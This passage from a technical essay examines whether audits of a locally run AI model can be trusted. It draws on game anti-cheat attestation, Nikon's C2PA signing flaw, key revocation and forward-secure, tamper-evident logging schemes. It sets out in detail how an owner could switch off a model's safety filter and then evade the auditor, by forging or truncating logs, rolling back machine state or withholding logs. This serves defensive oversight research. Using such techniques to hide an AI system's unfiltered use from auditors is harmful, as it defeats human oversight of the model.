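Like the dishonest owner of a local model, a cheater in an online game controls the PC, wants to change how its software behaves and may be willing to spend a lot of time on it. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) announced that PC players of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released on November 14, 2025, would need a TPM and Secure Boot, a feature meant to ensure that a PC starts from a trusted state. A Microsoft server checks the PC's report, because a tampered PC could fake a passing result on a purely local check.

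Some honest players fail attestation because, as Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (June 2026) explains, some versions of AMD's TPM software return an error during the check. Activision passes such problems on to the manufacturers, who have to fix them. In the meantime, anyone whose PC fails can play only one playlist in each of two games, in a separate pool of players. If one player's PC fails, that player's whole party fails too.

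EA faced a similar choice with *Battlefield 6*. *Battlefield 6 says it's almost cheater‑free* reports that 92.5% of PC players had Secure Boot on by the end of the test period, and that 1.5%, or 15,000 in every million, couldn't enable it. When EA later decided to require TPM 2.0 as well, it gave players a warning period to fix their PCs. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) acknowledges that this let cheating rise slightly. The share of matches affected by at least one cheater went from 5.52% at the start of June 2026 to 6.59% at the end.

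EA had reported a rate of about 2% in the week after the game's release. It has since changed how it updates the figure, so the earlier and later rates aren't strictly comparable. Activision claimed that nearly 99% of matches in its test period were free of cheaters, but PC Gamer (2025) complained that the company hadn't explained how it reached such estimates. Neither company's figures isolate the effect of attestation, because both companies also use many other defences.

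The comparison with local AI fails for those other defences. Some players cheat with a gadget that alters the signals from their controller, which a report on how the PC started wouldn't reveal. Activision finds them by looking for play beyond normal human abilities, which it can do because matches run through its servers. It can also ban cheaters, and GamesRadar+ reports that it banned more than 263,000 from *Call of Duty* in a single year. The law firm's auditor can't watch how the lawyers use the model, and the model doesn't need anyone's server to keep working.

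### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released an update for its Z6III camera that supported a service for making images more credible (Nikon, 2025). The camera signed each photo under C2PA, an open standard for recording an image's origin and edits. The signature was supposed to show that a real camera had taken the picture.

Nikon's C2PA service for the Z6 III failed after eight days. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw that let the camera put a valid signature on an image it shouldn't have signed. Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. He didn't need to steal a key, because the camera signed the false image itself, much as AMD's chips did in the Mior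 attack.

Suspending the service stopped new cameras from joining, but cameras that already had certificates could go on signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud. About two weeks later, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Horshack's false images still passed after that, because the common checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. When he forced the check, the images failed. heise online's *Photo news* also found that some checking sites went on accepting them. Nikon couldn't change other people's tools, so Horshack asked the developers of one of the tools to make the check automatic.

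The service was still off almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The camera's next update came on October 14, 2026, and the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) doesn't mention restoring the service. The repair has taken more than 13 months so far, although the flaw was noticed in about a week.

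Camera attestation doesn't always require such a long repair. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* was operating in December 2026, and it checks that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. This check is sensible because a signature alone shows only which camera produced the file.

The flaw came to light quickly because Horshack, who found it, published his results and reported the problem with the checking tools. An owner who wanted to pass off false pictures would have kept quiet, and Nikon might have kept vouching for them for much longer.

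### Revoking a key that many people share

Suppose a key shared by 100,000 Android phones leaks, and 50 people use copies of it. Their phones will pass attestation until Google revokes the key, but revoking it will also make up to 100,000 phones fail whose owners did nothing wrong. A-SIT Plus says that Google weighs this damage before revoking a key. Copying a widely shared key therefore gives a dishonest owner some protection against revocation.

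Giving every device its own long-term key would solve this problem but create a privacy problem, because the key would identify the phone to every service that checked it. Remote key provisioning is a compromise that gives each app a different certificate, so services can't easily link their records of the same phone. Google can still cut off one compromised phone without affecting the others, but phones have to contact Google regularly. That privacy problem matters less for the law firm's workstation, since the auditor already knows whose machine it is.

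A revocation also requires a decision about whether old signatures stay valid. Nikon withdrew the credentials from every photo signed since the launch, including the genuine ones. *Aegon* (2026) proposes that phones sign receipts when AI agents on them access web content. If Google revokes a phone's key, new receipts fail, but receipts already verified stay valid. This rule preserves honest users' records, but also any forged receipts that were verified before the revocation.

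Neither rule suits a log that the auditor reads a month late. Suppose the vendor revokes the log-signing device's key on the 20th. The auditor hasn't verified anything yet, so there are no accepted entries to keep. Throwing out the whole month would punish an honest firm for someone else's leak. Accepting everything signed before the 20th could let in forged entries, because the key might have leaked on the 3rd, long before the vendor revoked it.

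The auditor also has to check the certificates on a secure machine. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to send them to a separate server they trust, because a compromised phone might falsely report that it passed.

### Deterrence and copying

The case for imperfect attestation is that most people won't go to much trouble to get around it. A-SIT Plus argues that leaked keys are a poor tool for large-scale fraud, since criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and extra infrastructure to use them. Phishing is cheaper, and many of the keys on offer are scams because Google has already revoked them or soon will. Sellers of game cheats have similar problems. Of the 112 cheat programs, sellers and related groups that EA was tracking in its June figures, 107 were reporting failures, detections or downtime.

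Mild penalties seem to work too. Activision says nearly two-thirds of the players it temporarily banned for using controller gadgets didn't use them again when they came back. Many had probably never thought of themselves as cheats, since ordinary shops sell the gadgets. The lawyer who switches off a filter to finish a brief is much more like these players than like someone who trades stolen keys.

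Only one attacker has to be skilled, because others can buy or reuse that person's work. *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight* (Kicevski, 2026) describes an $8.5 billion cheat economy that includes subscriptions, stolen accounts and tools for disguising a PC. A subscriber doesn't need to understand the TPM, and may pay only a monthly fee to get past an obstacle that would take an expert months to overcome. Leaked Android keys work in a similar way, and A-SIT Plus lists people who modify their own phones among those who benefit from them.

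EA's figures give a rough idea of how these two forces balance. If a typical match had 64 players and cheaters were spread evenly among them, finding cheaters in 6.59% of matches would mean that about one player in 1,000 was cheating. That compliance rate would be excellent for a law firm or a regulator worried about careless use, but poor for a filter meant to stop the rare person who wants help with a weapon, because that person has the strongest reason to get around it.

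Copying may also be a bigger problem for AI models than for games. Cheat sellers have to keep updating their products because game publishers keep changing their defences and can shut out anyone they catch cheating. But someone who gets a usable copy of a model without its filter can run it on a PC that doesn't use attestation, and the copy will still work years later.

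## Forward-secure logs and the entries already written

Premise 4 is that nobody can alter existing log entries unnoticed. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and their solution is stronger than any available for the first three premises. But it assumes that the machine was trustworthy when it wrote the entries, so on its own it protects against a later intruder but not a dishonest owner.

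### Hash chains

Many logs for AI systems use a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools an AI agent may use, stores each entry with a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and a new hash computed from both of those and the entry's contents. If someone edits the second entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the third. A program can recompute the chain from the beginning and report the first break. *VCT* (2026), which produces verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, uses a hash chain within each branch of a conversation.

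A hash chain can also remain verifiable after confidential text is deleted. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover digests of the contents, not the stored text, so the operator can delete an old request without breaking the chain. A law firm could erase a client's documents when it no longer needs them and keep the record of what the filter decided.

Anyone can compute a hash, though, so someone who can write to the whole file can change the second entry, recompute its hash, copy that into the third, and repeat this to the end, leaving a chain with no breaks. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI agents' genome designs for biological dangers, has this problem in its current release because one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. The chain detects accidental damage and edits by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by that administrator. Both systems let the operator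 keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere (see "Whether a log read late is complete").

A secret key helps protect entries already written only if the key changes over time. If the workstation added a MAC to every entry under one permanent key, an intruder who copied that key in December could forge entries dated the previous January.

### Changing the key after every entry

The solution from the late 1990s is to replace the key each time the machine uses it. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, develop a definition of security that they first proposed for audit logs in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked out a full protocol along similar lines, and published a journal version as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The core of it takes four steps:

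1. Before the first entry, the workstation and the auditor agree on a secret starting key, *k*(1).
2. For each entry *m*(*i*), the workstation computes a tag, *t*(*i*) = MAC(*k*(*i*), *m*(*i*)), and stores it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, *k*(*i* + 1) = H(*k*(*i*)).
4. It erases *k*(*i*).

H is a one-way hash function. Anyone with *k*(3) can compute *k*(4), but nobody knows a practical way to get from *k*(4) back to *k*(3). The auditor kept *k*(1) and can therefore derive every later key and check every tag. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) counts it as a drawback that checking the thousandth entry means deriving a thousand keys in order. An ordinary computer would do that almost instantly, so the delay hardly matters for a log as short as the law firm's.

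Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a second key derived from *k*(*i*), so an intruder who steals today's key can't read yesterday's entries. This is useful if the log quotes clients' documents. The encryption key also depends on the entry's type, so whoever holds *k*(1) can let another person read only some types. The law firm might let its auditor read the filter's verdicts but not the lawyers' questions. Someone other than the auditor would then have to hold *k*(1), because anyone who has it can derive all the encryption keys.

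### Five entries and a stolen key

Suppose an intruder takes over the workstation just after it has written the third of five entries. By then the workstation has computed *k*(4) and erased *k*(3), so the intruder finds only *k*(4).

| Entry | What happened | Key for the tag | Can the intruder change the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The filter approved an answer | *k*(1), erased | No |
| 2 | The filter blocked an answer | *k*(2), erased | No |
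| 3 | Someone logged in from an unknown address | *k*(3), erased | No |
| 4 | The intruder switched the filter off | *k*(4), stolen | Yes |
| 5 | The model answered without a filter | *k*(5) = H(*k*(4)) | Yes |

The intruder would most like to change entry 3, which records the break-in, but can't compute the tag a new version would need, because that tag must be made with *k*(3). Swapping entries 1 and 2 fails too, because the auditor checks the first entry with *k*(1) and the second with *k*(2). But the intruder can replace entries 4 and 5 with records of two harmless, filtered answers and compute correct tags for both, so all five entries the auditor receives will have valid tags.

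Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who arrives before the workstation has replaced *k*(3) can change entry 3 as well. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, describes a serious gap of this kind in Linux, which puts new log entries in a queue. Most secure logging systems computed the entries' tags only later. In 2020, Paccagnella and colleagues showed that an attacker could gain administrator rights during the delay and alter the record of the break-in before it had a tag. According to Hoang and colleagues, this attack broke every secure logging system for Linux except KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella's team then built.

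The auditor also has to check every tag. In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, each tag covers the latest link of a hash chain, and each link depends on all the earlier entries. Even so, checking only the last tag is unsafe, as Ma and Tsudik show in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. The intruder in the example could alter entry 2, recompute the chain, and use the stolen key to make a valid tag for entry 5. The tags on entries 2 and 3 would no longer match, but an auditor who checked only the last tag would miss the change.

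The longer the log stays on the machine after the theft, the more entries an intruder can forge. Schneier and Kelsey therefore suggest that a machine at high risk should send its entries away more often than a safer one. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) combines the two approaches for smart devices. Each device sends hashes of its entries to a trusted server, and a forward-secure chain covers the entries it hasn't yet reported. One server stores about 8 kilobytes per device per hour and can process about 700,000 entries a second, so an unreliable connection is more likely to be the obstacle than the server.

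### Forward authenticity

Cryptographers define this kind of security as a game between an attacker and the logging system. Hoang and colleagues call the property forward authenticity. Written for the simple scheme above, their game goes like this:

1. The system picks a random starting key.
2. The attacker chooses the entries *m*(1), …, *m*(*i*) and sees the tag on each.
3. The attacker receives *k*(*i* + 1), the key that remains after entry *i*.
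4. The attacker produces a different entry *m*′ and a tag *t*′.

The attacker wins if *m*′ ≠ *m*(*i*) and *t*′ = MAC(*k*(*i*), *m*′). The attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr[the attacker wins]

and the log has forward authenticity if this probability is negligible for any attacker with realistic computing power. The game is generous to the attacker, since real intruders seldom choose the entries that record their own break-ins. It also covers later thefts, because someone who steals *k*(*i* + 1) can compute every key after it.

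The simple formulas have a subtle flaw when judged by this standard. They use *k*(*i*) both to make a tag and to derive the next key. KennyLoggings did the same, and Hoang and colleagues point out that this invalidated the proof it was supposed to inherit from Bellare and Yee. They don't report an attack, and they think a different proof is possible if one makes a stronger assumption about the hash function. Their own system, QuickLog, avoids the issue by keeping a separate secret, *s*(*i*), that never makes a tag:

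*s*(*i* + 1) = F(*s*(*i*), 0) and *k*(*i* + 1) = F(*s*(*i*), 1)

where F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret. If the machine writes no more than about a billion entries between audits, Hoang and colleagues calculate that breaking the scheme would take roughly 2^96 steps, which is far beyond any computer.

### Truncation and aggregate tags

The intruder in the example can't change entry 3, but can delete it along with entries 4 and 5. Entries 1 and 2 still have valid tags, and as *BioFirewall* observes, every initial part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik consider this attack, called truncation, realistic because an intruder naturally wants to remove the entries written just before the break-in.

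An intruder who truncates the log after entry 2 can't continue it, because the next entry would need a tag made with *k*(3). The workstation will therefore appear to have stopped logging. Schneier and Kelsey make truncation easier to notice by ending each log with a closing entry, after which the machine erases the last key. The intruder can't forge a closing entry as entry 3 either. But a crash also leaves a log without a closing entry, so the auditor would have to treat every crash as suspicious.

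Ma and Tsudik's solution is to keep one tag for the whole log. The workstation folds each new tag into an aggregate:

*A*(*i*) = H(*A*(*i* − 1), *t*(*i*)), starting from *A*(1) = *t*(1)

It then erases both *t*(*i*) and *A*(*i* − 1). In the example, the intruder finds only *k*(4) and *A*(3). A log of two entries would need *A*(2), which the workstation erased and which nobody can recompute without *k*(1) and *k*(2). The intruder can either keep the first three entries intact and build on *A*(3), or submit a log that fails the check. (This assumes that the intruder has no saved copy of the machine from before entry 3. Rolling a machine back to such a copy is a matter for the next section.)

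The definition of security has to change to cover truncation. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) defines security against an attacker who takes the machine's current secrets and aggregate tag after it has written *q* entries. The attacker then submits *r* entries with a tag of their choice, and wins if the tag is correct and either *r* < *q* or any of the first *q* entries has changed. A log that leaves all its old tags readable fails this test, because the attacker can cut the log at any point and submit the old tag for that point.

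With an aggregate tag, if a single character changes anywhere in the month's log, the whole log fails verification and the auditor can't tell where the change is. A disk error on the 3rd would cast doubt on everything the law firm did until the 30th. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by occasionally saving an encrypted copy of the aggregate tag in the log. The auditor can decrypt these copies to find the last point at which the log was intact, but an intruder can't reuse them to shorten the log.

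### Checking a log without a secret key

So far, the auditor has needed *k*(1), and anyone who has *k*(1) can write a false log with valid tags. If the auditor accused the law firm of switching off the filter and produced a log as evidence, the firm could reasonably reply that the auditor had made it up, and the tags wouldn't show who had written it.

Ma and Tsudik's first scheme uses two starting keys and two aggregate tags. The person who checks the log receives one key, and a trusted server keeps the other. Someone with the first key can alter the log and recompute the first tag but not the second, and only the server can detect the mismatch.

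Public-key signatures are a better solution, because the auditor then holds nothing that could forge an entry. The workstation signs with a private key that it keeps replacing. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used this approach to separate writing a log from verifying it. Ma and Tsudik's second scheme adds an aggregate signature that also exposes truncation. Their scheme supports a fixed number of key changes. When none remain, the workstation uses its last private key to sign the next public key, so the auditor can follow the sequence from one batch of keys to the next.

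Signatures are slower than MACs. Ma and Tsudik tested three aggregate signature schemes on a laptop with a 1.73-gigahertz processor. Adding an entry took between 5.55 and 30 milliseconds, and checking 10,000 entries took between 21 seconds and five and a half minutes. That is easily fast enough for the law firm's thousand requests a month, but far too slow for a program that logs everything an operating system does.

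The history of these schemes is also a reason for caution. Ma and Tsudik claimed provable security, but *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) reports that Hartung later found attacks on two variants of their signatures and on a similar scheme, LogFAS. The attacks could recover secret keys and forge logs.

### EmLog

EmLog is an early attempt to keep a log inside the TEE of a small device, such as a health monitor or a thermostat. An ordinary program collects the log entries and passes them to a trusted program inside Arm's TrustZone. The trusted program computes a MAC for each entry, groups the entries into blocks and signs each block. It then encrypts the blocks and saves them in the device's ordinary storage.

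All the MAC keys come from a root key that only the TEE can use. Separate keys sign the blocks and encrypt them for storage. The root key produces an intermediate key for each group of blocks, the intermediate key produces the first block key in that group, and each block key produces the keys for its entries. Shepherd and colleagues chose this design to limit the damage from a leak. Someone who steals a block key can compute MACs for later blocks only within the same group, and someone who steals an intermediate key can do so only for that key's group.

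The exception is the root key, which stays on the device and can regenerate the MAC keys for both old and new entries. To forge a whole block, a thief would also need the signing key, but the device keeps that too. EmLog therefore relies on the TEE to protect entries already written, whereas Schneier and Kelsey's protocol relies on erasing old keys.

Shepherd and colleagues tested EmLog on a development board with an eight-core, 1.2-gigahertz processor. EmLog handled 430 to 625 entries a second, which would be plenty for a record of questions and answers. The protected log took up about five times as much storage as the original, partly because the prototype reserved 256 bytes for the text of every entry, however short it was.

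Saving a block securely took about 116 milliseconds, so the device ran faster if it held many blocks in memory and saved them together. In the largest test it held 5,000 entries, and a power cut would have erased them all. That risk is tolerable for a thermostat, but an owner who wants to hide recent activity could unplug the device to erase entries it hasn't saved. The ordinary operating system can also delete the encrypted files, though it can't read or alter them. Shepherd and colleagues exclude physical and side-channel attacks, and advise caution about using EmLog for military or government work.

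### Nitro

Zhao and colleagues built Nitro, a much faster system for Linux servers. It records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A log this detailed would be excessive for a chatbot but more useful for an AI agent that can run commands, because it would show what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

Nitro runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and computes each tag immediately. This closes most of the gap that Paccagnella and colleagues exploited, assuming an attacker needs at least a moment to turn a system call into administrator rights. Each processor core has its own key and aggregate tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. On a 36-core machine, the secrets take up about 1.2 kilobytes. KennyLoggings kept 3.2 megabytes of keys ready in memory, which exposed far more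 secret data to side-channel attacks.

The tests measured how many entries each system lost under extreme load. QuickLog2 is an improved version of QuickLog, and eAudit is a fast logger with no protection against tampering.

| Stress test | QuickLog2 | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.92% lost | 1.94% lost | 0.37% lost |
| Searching for files | 97.96% lost | 2.65% lost | 1.91% lost |
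| Reading and writing files | 98.03% lost | 4.94% lost | 2.17% lost |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.92% lost | 0.00% lost | 0.00% lost |

Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro also slowed the machine down much less than earlier systems, performing 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and two to 10 times better with ordinary programs such as a web browser. QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the processor time a task needed. Simply adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit produced a system that lost up to 52% of its entries. Nitro's speed came from designing the logging and the cryptography together, and from shortening the entries. In the mail-server test, entries averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for Linux's standard logger.

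If a machine computes a tag for an entry and then drops the entry because a buffer is full, the aggregate tag won't match the log, and the auditor will see the same failure as if someone had deleted the entry on purpose. A busy server that loses 2% of its entries could raise false alarms at every audit, though a workstation that answers a few dozen questions a day should rarely lose any.

### False entries and keys that survive

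Forward security does not ensure that an entry was true when the machine wrote it. Schneier and Kelsey state that after a takeover, the machine will write whatever the attacker wants. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), an audit trail for AI agents that use tools, explicitly accepts the same limit. If the law firm's own administrator changed the logging program before the first entry so that it recorded "filter on" even when the filter was off, the false entries would still have valid tags.

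The guarantee also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey, Hoang and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all assume that nobody can recover a deleted key. Erasure can fail by accident, since a compiler may remove the code that fills the old key's memory with zeros if that code seems to have no purpose. QuickLog avoids this by writing the new key over the old one. An owner can defeat erasure more easily, by copying *k*(1) during installation or keeping a backup of the whole machine. With *k*(1), the law firm could rewrite the entire month's log the night before the auditor's visit.

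A TEE helps with both problems. If the filter and the logging program run in the same TEE, the entry about each answer comes directly from the program that checked it, and the administrator can't insert a false verdict between the two. EmLog doesn't protect ordinary programs' entries this way, because they start outside the TEE, where an attacker can change them before they arrive. Attestation can also show the auditor that the approved logging program is running, including the part that erases keys. That program can generate *k*(1) inside the TEE and encrypt it for the auditor, so the owner never sees it.

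The TEE and the changing key each partly make up for the other's weaknesses. If an intruder breaks into the TEE on the 20th and steals the current key, the entries from the 1st to the 19th remain safe, as long as the device doesn't also hold a root key like EmLog's. A failure of memory freshness is more serious, because it could let an attacker restore an old encrypted copy of memory that still contains an erased key (see "Published breaks of trusted hardware"). An owner who breaks the TEE before the first entry can copy *k*(1). An owner with a stolen attestation key doesn't need to break the TEE, because they can pass off an imitation of the logging program as genuine.

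The auditor might not know which of these things happened, or when. The entries written before the break remain trustworthy, but the auditor can't tell from the tags where they end. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a successful attack may go unlogged, so nobody can be certain that a machine had not been compromised by a given time. They add that a clever attacker could log a fake attack several hours after the real one. An auditor who mistook the fake attack for the real one would accept everything the attacker had forged in between.

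## Whether a log read late is complete

Premise 5 is that the auditor receives the whole log. Keys that change over time protect old entries, and an aggregate tag shows whether the log has been shortened, but both protections fail if anyone kept the first key or an old copy of the machine. The law firm could easily have kept either, and it has a month before anyone checks the log.

### Three questions about one file

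PALA-1, the log format for AI systems cut off from outside services, is useful here because Sparysh and Verteletskyi require checking software to report the answers to three questions separately, rather than merge them into a single pass or fail.

| Question | What the auditor needs | What the check can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Is the log consistent with itself? | Only the log | Records that someone changed, reordered or removed from the middle |
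| Is all of it there? | An anchor (the latest hash, kept elsewhere) | Records missing from the end, an older copy, a different log |
| Did it exist at the stated time? | A receipt from a witness, an outside party that recorded the hash | A whole log invented afterwards |

PALA-1 is an individual internet draft from September 2026 and has no standing as a standard. It expires in March 2027, and readers may cite it only as work in progress. But the format is fairly well tested. Four people besides its original programmer, three of them outsiders at the time, wrote their own versions from the text and reproduced the published test results.

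For the first question, the software checks that the hash chain is intact and that the record numbers rise by exactly one. If someone removes 50 records and links the rest together again, the gap in the numbering reveals the removal. If they also renumber the remaining records, only the check for the second question can reveal it.

Gaps can also have innocent causes. A busy machine may have to drop records, so PALA-1 requires it to record how many it dropped and over what period. PALA-1 also uses separate records for the start and end of a task, so a crash leaves a start record with no end record. For an agent's tool calls, the start record must be written before anyone knows the result.

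The second check compares the end of the log with the anchor. If they match, the log is complete up to the anchor. If the anchor matches an earlier record, somebody added records after the last anchoring, perhaps just before a crash. If the anchor matches no record, someone has replaced the log, shortened it or gone back to an older copy. When Sparysh and Verteletskyi removed the last of 12 test records, the log still passed the first check but failed the second. Without an anchor, the software must report completeness as "not checked".

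Answering the third question requires help from outside the machine, because a timestamp is only as reliable as the machine's clock. A cheap device without a battery may start up with its clock set to 1970. A workstation has a better clock, but its owner can set it to any date.

### Hardware keys, counters and witnesses

PALA-1 ranks the evidence behind a log in levels:

| Level | What it adds | What it shows | What it leaves open |
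|---|---|---|---|
| A | A hash chain and a local anchor | Changes and, with the anchor, missing records | An owner who controls both |
| B | A key held in hardware | Which device signed the log | A new log signed by the same device |
| B+ | A hardware counter that only goes up | A log that starts again from the beginning | A log moved to another machine |
| C | An outside witness | That the log existed by a certain time | Everything since the witness's last receipt |

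Suppose the law firm deletes its log on the 29th, writes 1,000 harmless records and has the workstation's TPM sign them. The signature is genuine, because a TPM will sign any log its owner gives it. The signature shows which machine signed the records, but not when the recorded events happened or whether they happened.

Putting the logging program in a TEE makes this harder but does not rule it out. The owner could start a new instance of the approved program, set the clock back and feed it 1,000 harmless questions overnight. The program would log them all, so the auditor would receive a log that came from the approved program but showed a month of use that never took place.

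A hardware counter can show whether someone has restored old data or restarted a log. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains that a program raises the counter and saves the new value with its encrypted data as a version number. If someone restores old data, its version number no longer matches the counter. Likewise, a log that starts again at record 1 does not match a counter that reads 1,000.

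A counter stays with its machine, so a log moved to a new workstation loses its link to the old count. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), confidential virtual machines have no such counters and must rely on an outside party to check whether their stored data is current. A counter also may not reveal a second copy of a program running alongside the first. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 designs for Intel's SGX in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* and found that about 20% were insecure against such copies, including some that used counters.

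Physical access can defeat the counters too. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) restored old TPM data on laptops whose storage chips had counters meant to prevent this. None of the companies they informed has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, though Microsoft now recommends longer PINs.

A witness can rule out an invented log because it received the hash before the firm invented the log. If the firm sent a hash on the 10th and invents a new history on the 29th, the new log would have to match the old hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make one that does. Sparysh and Verteletskyi therefore rank a witness above a hardware key. They also don't let the machine mark a record as witnessed when writing it, since no witness has seen it yet. A later record holds the witness's receipt and lists the records that the receipt covers.

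*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) defines such a receipt as proof that the file existed in that form "at or before the commitment time". This gives the latest possible date but not the earliest. The firm could invent a week of records on Sunday afternoon and send the hash on Sunday evening. But because the receipt goes into the chain, the records that follow must be newer than it. Two receipts an hour apart therefore leave only about an hour in which someone could have written most of the records between them.

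### A thousand records and one receipt

Suppose the workstation writes 1,000 records in a month. At noon on the 27th, a witness receives the hash of record 900 and returns a signed receipt, which the workstation stores as record 901. On the 30th the auditor collects the log and finds no errors in the chain or the receipt.

| Part of the log | What the auditor may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
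| Records 1 to 900 | They existed in this form and order by noon on the 27th | Whether they are true, and whether the machine left anything out |
| Records 901 to 1,000 | They follow from record 900 and are newer than the receipt | Whether they are the original records or replacements |
| After record 1,000 | Nothing | Whether there were more records |

If the firm had deleted the last 50 records, the remaining 950 would pass the same checks. If it had deleted the last 150, the witnessed hash would match nothing in the log, so the auditor would know something was wrong.

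An anchor on the firm's own machine might match record 1,000, but the match helps show that the log is complete only if the suspect is an intruder who couldn't access the anchor.

Melegassi (2026) says in *The MVPS Operational Log Format*, another individual draft, that the gap between anchors is the longest stretch that can disappear from the end of a log unnoticed, which here is 100 records. The auditor can't shorten the gap by getting a fresh receipt for record 1,000 on the 30th, because the firm has already had three days to rewrite the end of the log.

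### What can happen between contacts

In a rollback, someone restores an older copy of stored data. A TEE alone doesn't prevent this. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that a TEE protects a program only while the program runs. Once the power is off, someone can replace the program's saved data with an older version.

Suppose a lawyer switches the filter off on the 29th. That evening someone shuts the workstation down, restores the backup from the 27th and restarts it. The logging program finds a valid log ending at record 900 and continues from there. According to *Rollbaccine* (2025), a restarting program can't distinguish restoring the backup from an ordinary crash. If the program loses a few records whenever the power fails, the same loss could be accidental or deliberate.

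Keshavarzi and colleagues keep the data on several machines, so that the others still have what one has lost. This needs no hardware counters, but it assumes that rollbacks don't happen on too many machines at once. That assumption is reasonable for faults in a data centre, but not for a law firm that owns all the machines and could roll them all back.

The firm could also lose the log altogether. Suppose an auditor oversees 200 firms with one workstation each, and one workstation in 50 breaks down by accident each month. Four logs will be missing every month. If a fifth firm withholds its log to hide something, the auditor won't be able to tell it from the others, because a device that never reports could be broken, offline or deliberately blocked from reporting.

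Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that the auditor declare the claim undecidable in such cases, name the missing record, and report the loss separately as a failure of record-keeping. That is fair to a firm whose disk failed, but it could make losing the log the best choice for a firm that has broken the rules. Delayed auditing therefore depends partly on the firm's willingness to be caught, unless losing a log also has consequences and repeated losses have worse ones.

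### Responses to delay

The published responses address different parts of the problem.

| Response | What it adds | What a dishonest owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory check-in | Someone notices a missed report | Blame a fault, or alter records between reports |
| Permission that expires | A silent machine eventually stops working | Misuse the model until the permission runs out |
| Write-once storage | Nobody can rewrite what it holds | Replace the storage, or never write to it |
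| Publishing a hash | The owner can't replace earlier records unnoticed | Withhold the hash, or alter records made since the last one |

Koisser and Sadeghi's system for smart devices is close to a mandatory check-in. A device may report irregularly, but it must send the trusted server a closing hash for each period, such as an hour. An intruder who blocks the reports and deletes the unsent entries can't produce the correct hash. Client documents would stay in the building, since the device sends only hashes and times. Another device that took part in an event can also obtain a receipt and use it later to prove that the first device logged the event.

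A log is easier to check for completeness if it distinguishes periods with no activity from periods whose records never arrived. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments* (El Khatabi, 2026) describes a gateway that collects records from devices and groups them by day. The devices may report every few hours, every few weeks or irregularly. The gateway can publish a record for an empty day, which shows that it was working and received nothing, but the device may still have been active all day.

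*CVM-Store* can make check-ins compulsory by holding back further changes until an outside party confirms the previous batch. A crash or rollback then loses at most one batch. A faster setting lets work continue before the confirmation arrives, but can lose two batches. Under the stricter setting, a workstation cut off for a month would stop recording after its first batch, and if the model had to wait for the log, the lawyers would have to stop using it.

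Permission that expires goes further by making the model unusable without regular contact. The 14-day certificates on newer Android phones work similarly, although their expiry removes the ability to prove something about the phone. An offline machine also needs a trustworthy clock to detect when its permission has expired. It could count uses instead, as the microcontroller in the VECODI experiment did, but an owner who can roll back the count regains the used-up permission. Either way, an honest firm might lose the use of its model during a long internet outage, and a local model is supposed to avoid that dependence on a connection.

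Write-once storage is the simplest option. *Agent Flight Recorder*, the audit trail for AI agents, treats it as sufficient for internal audits when combined with a hash chain. The law firm's partners could use this combination to check on their own lawyers, but an outside auditor would still have to trust the firm not to swap the storage for another set.

### Transparency services and their cost

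The fourth response, publishing a hash, has the strongest formal backing. In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force published RFC 9943, which is a proposed standard, unlike PALA-1. In it, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a transparency service, which works a little like a notary. (Birkholz also co-wrote the attestation vocabulary in RFC 9334.) The law firm would use it like this:

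1. The workstation signs a statement containing the log's latest hash.
2. The service checks the signature and its own rules for accepting statements.
3. It adds the statement to a list that nobody should be able to change or reorder.
4. It returns a signed receipt, which the auditor can check without going online.

The service has to show everyone the same list, so it can't give the firm one history and the auditor another. Anyone with access can also see every statement the firm has registered under a given identity. If the firm keeps two logs and registers both, the auditor can find the second, provided the firm and the auditor agreed in advance which identity the workstation would use.

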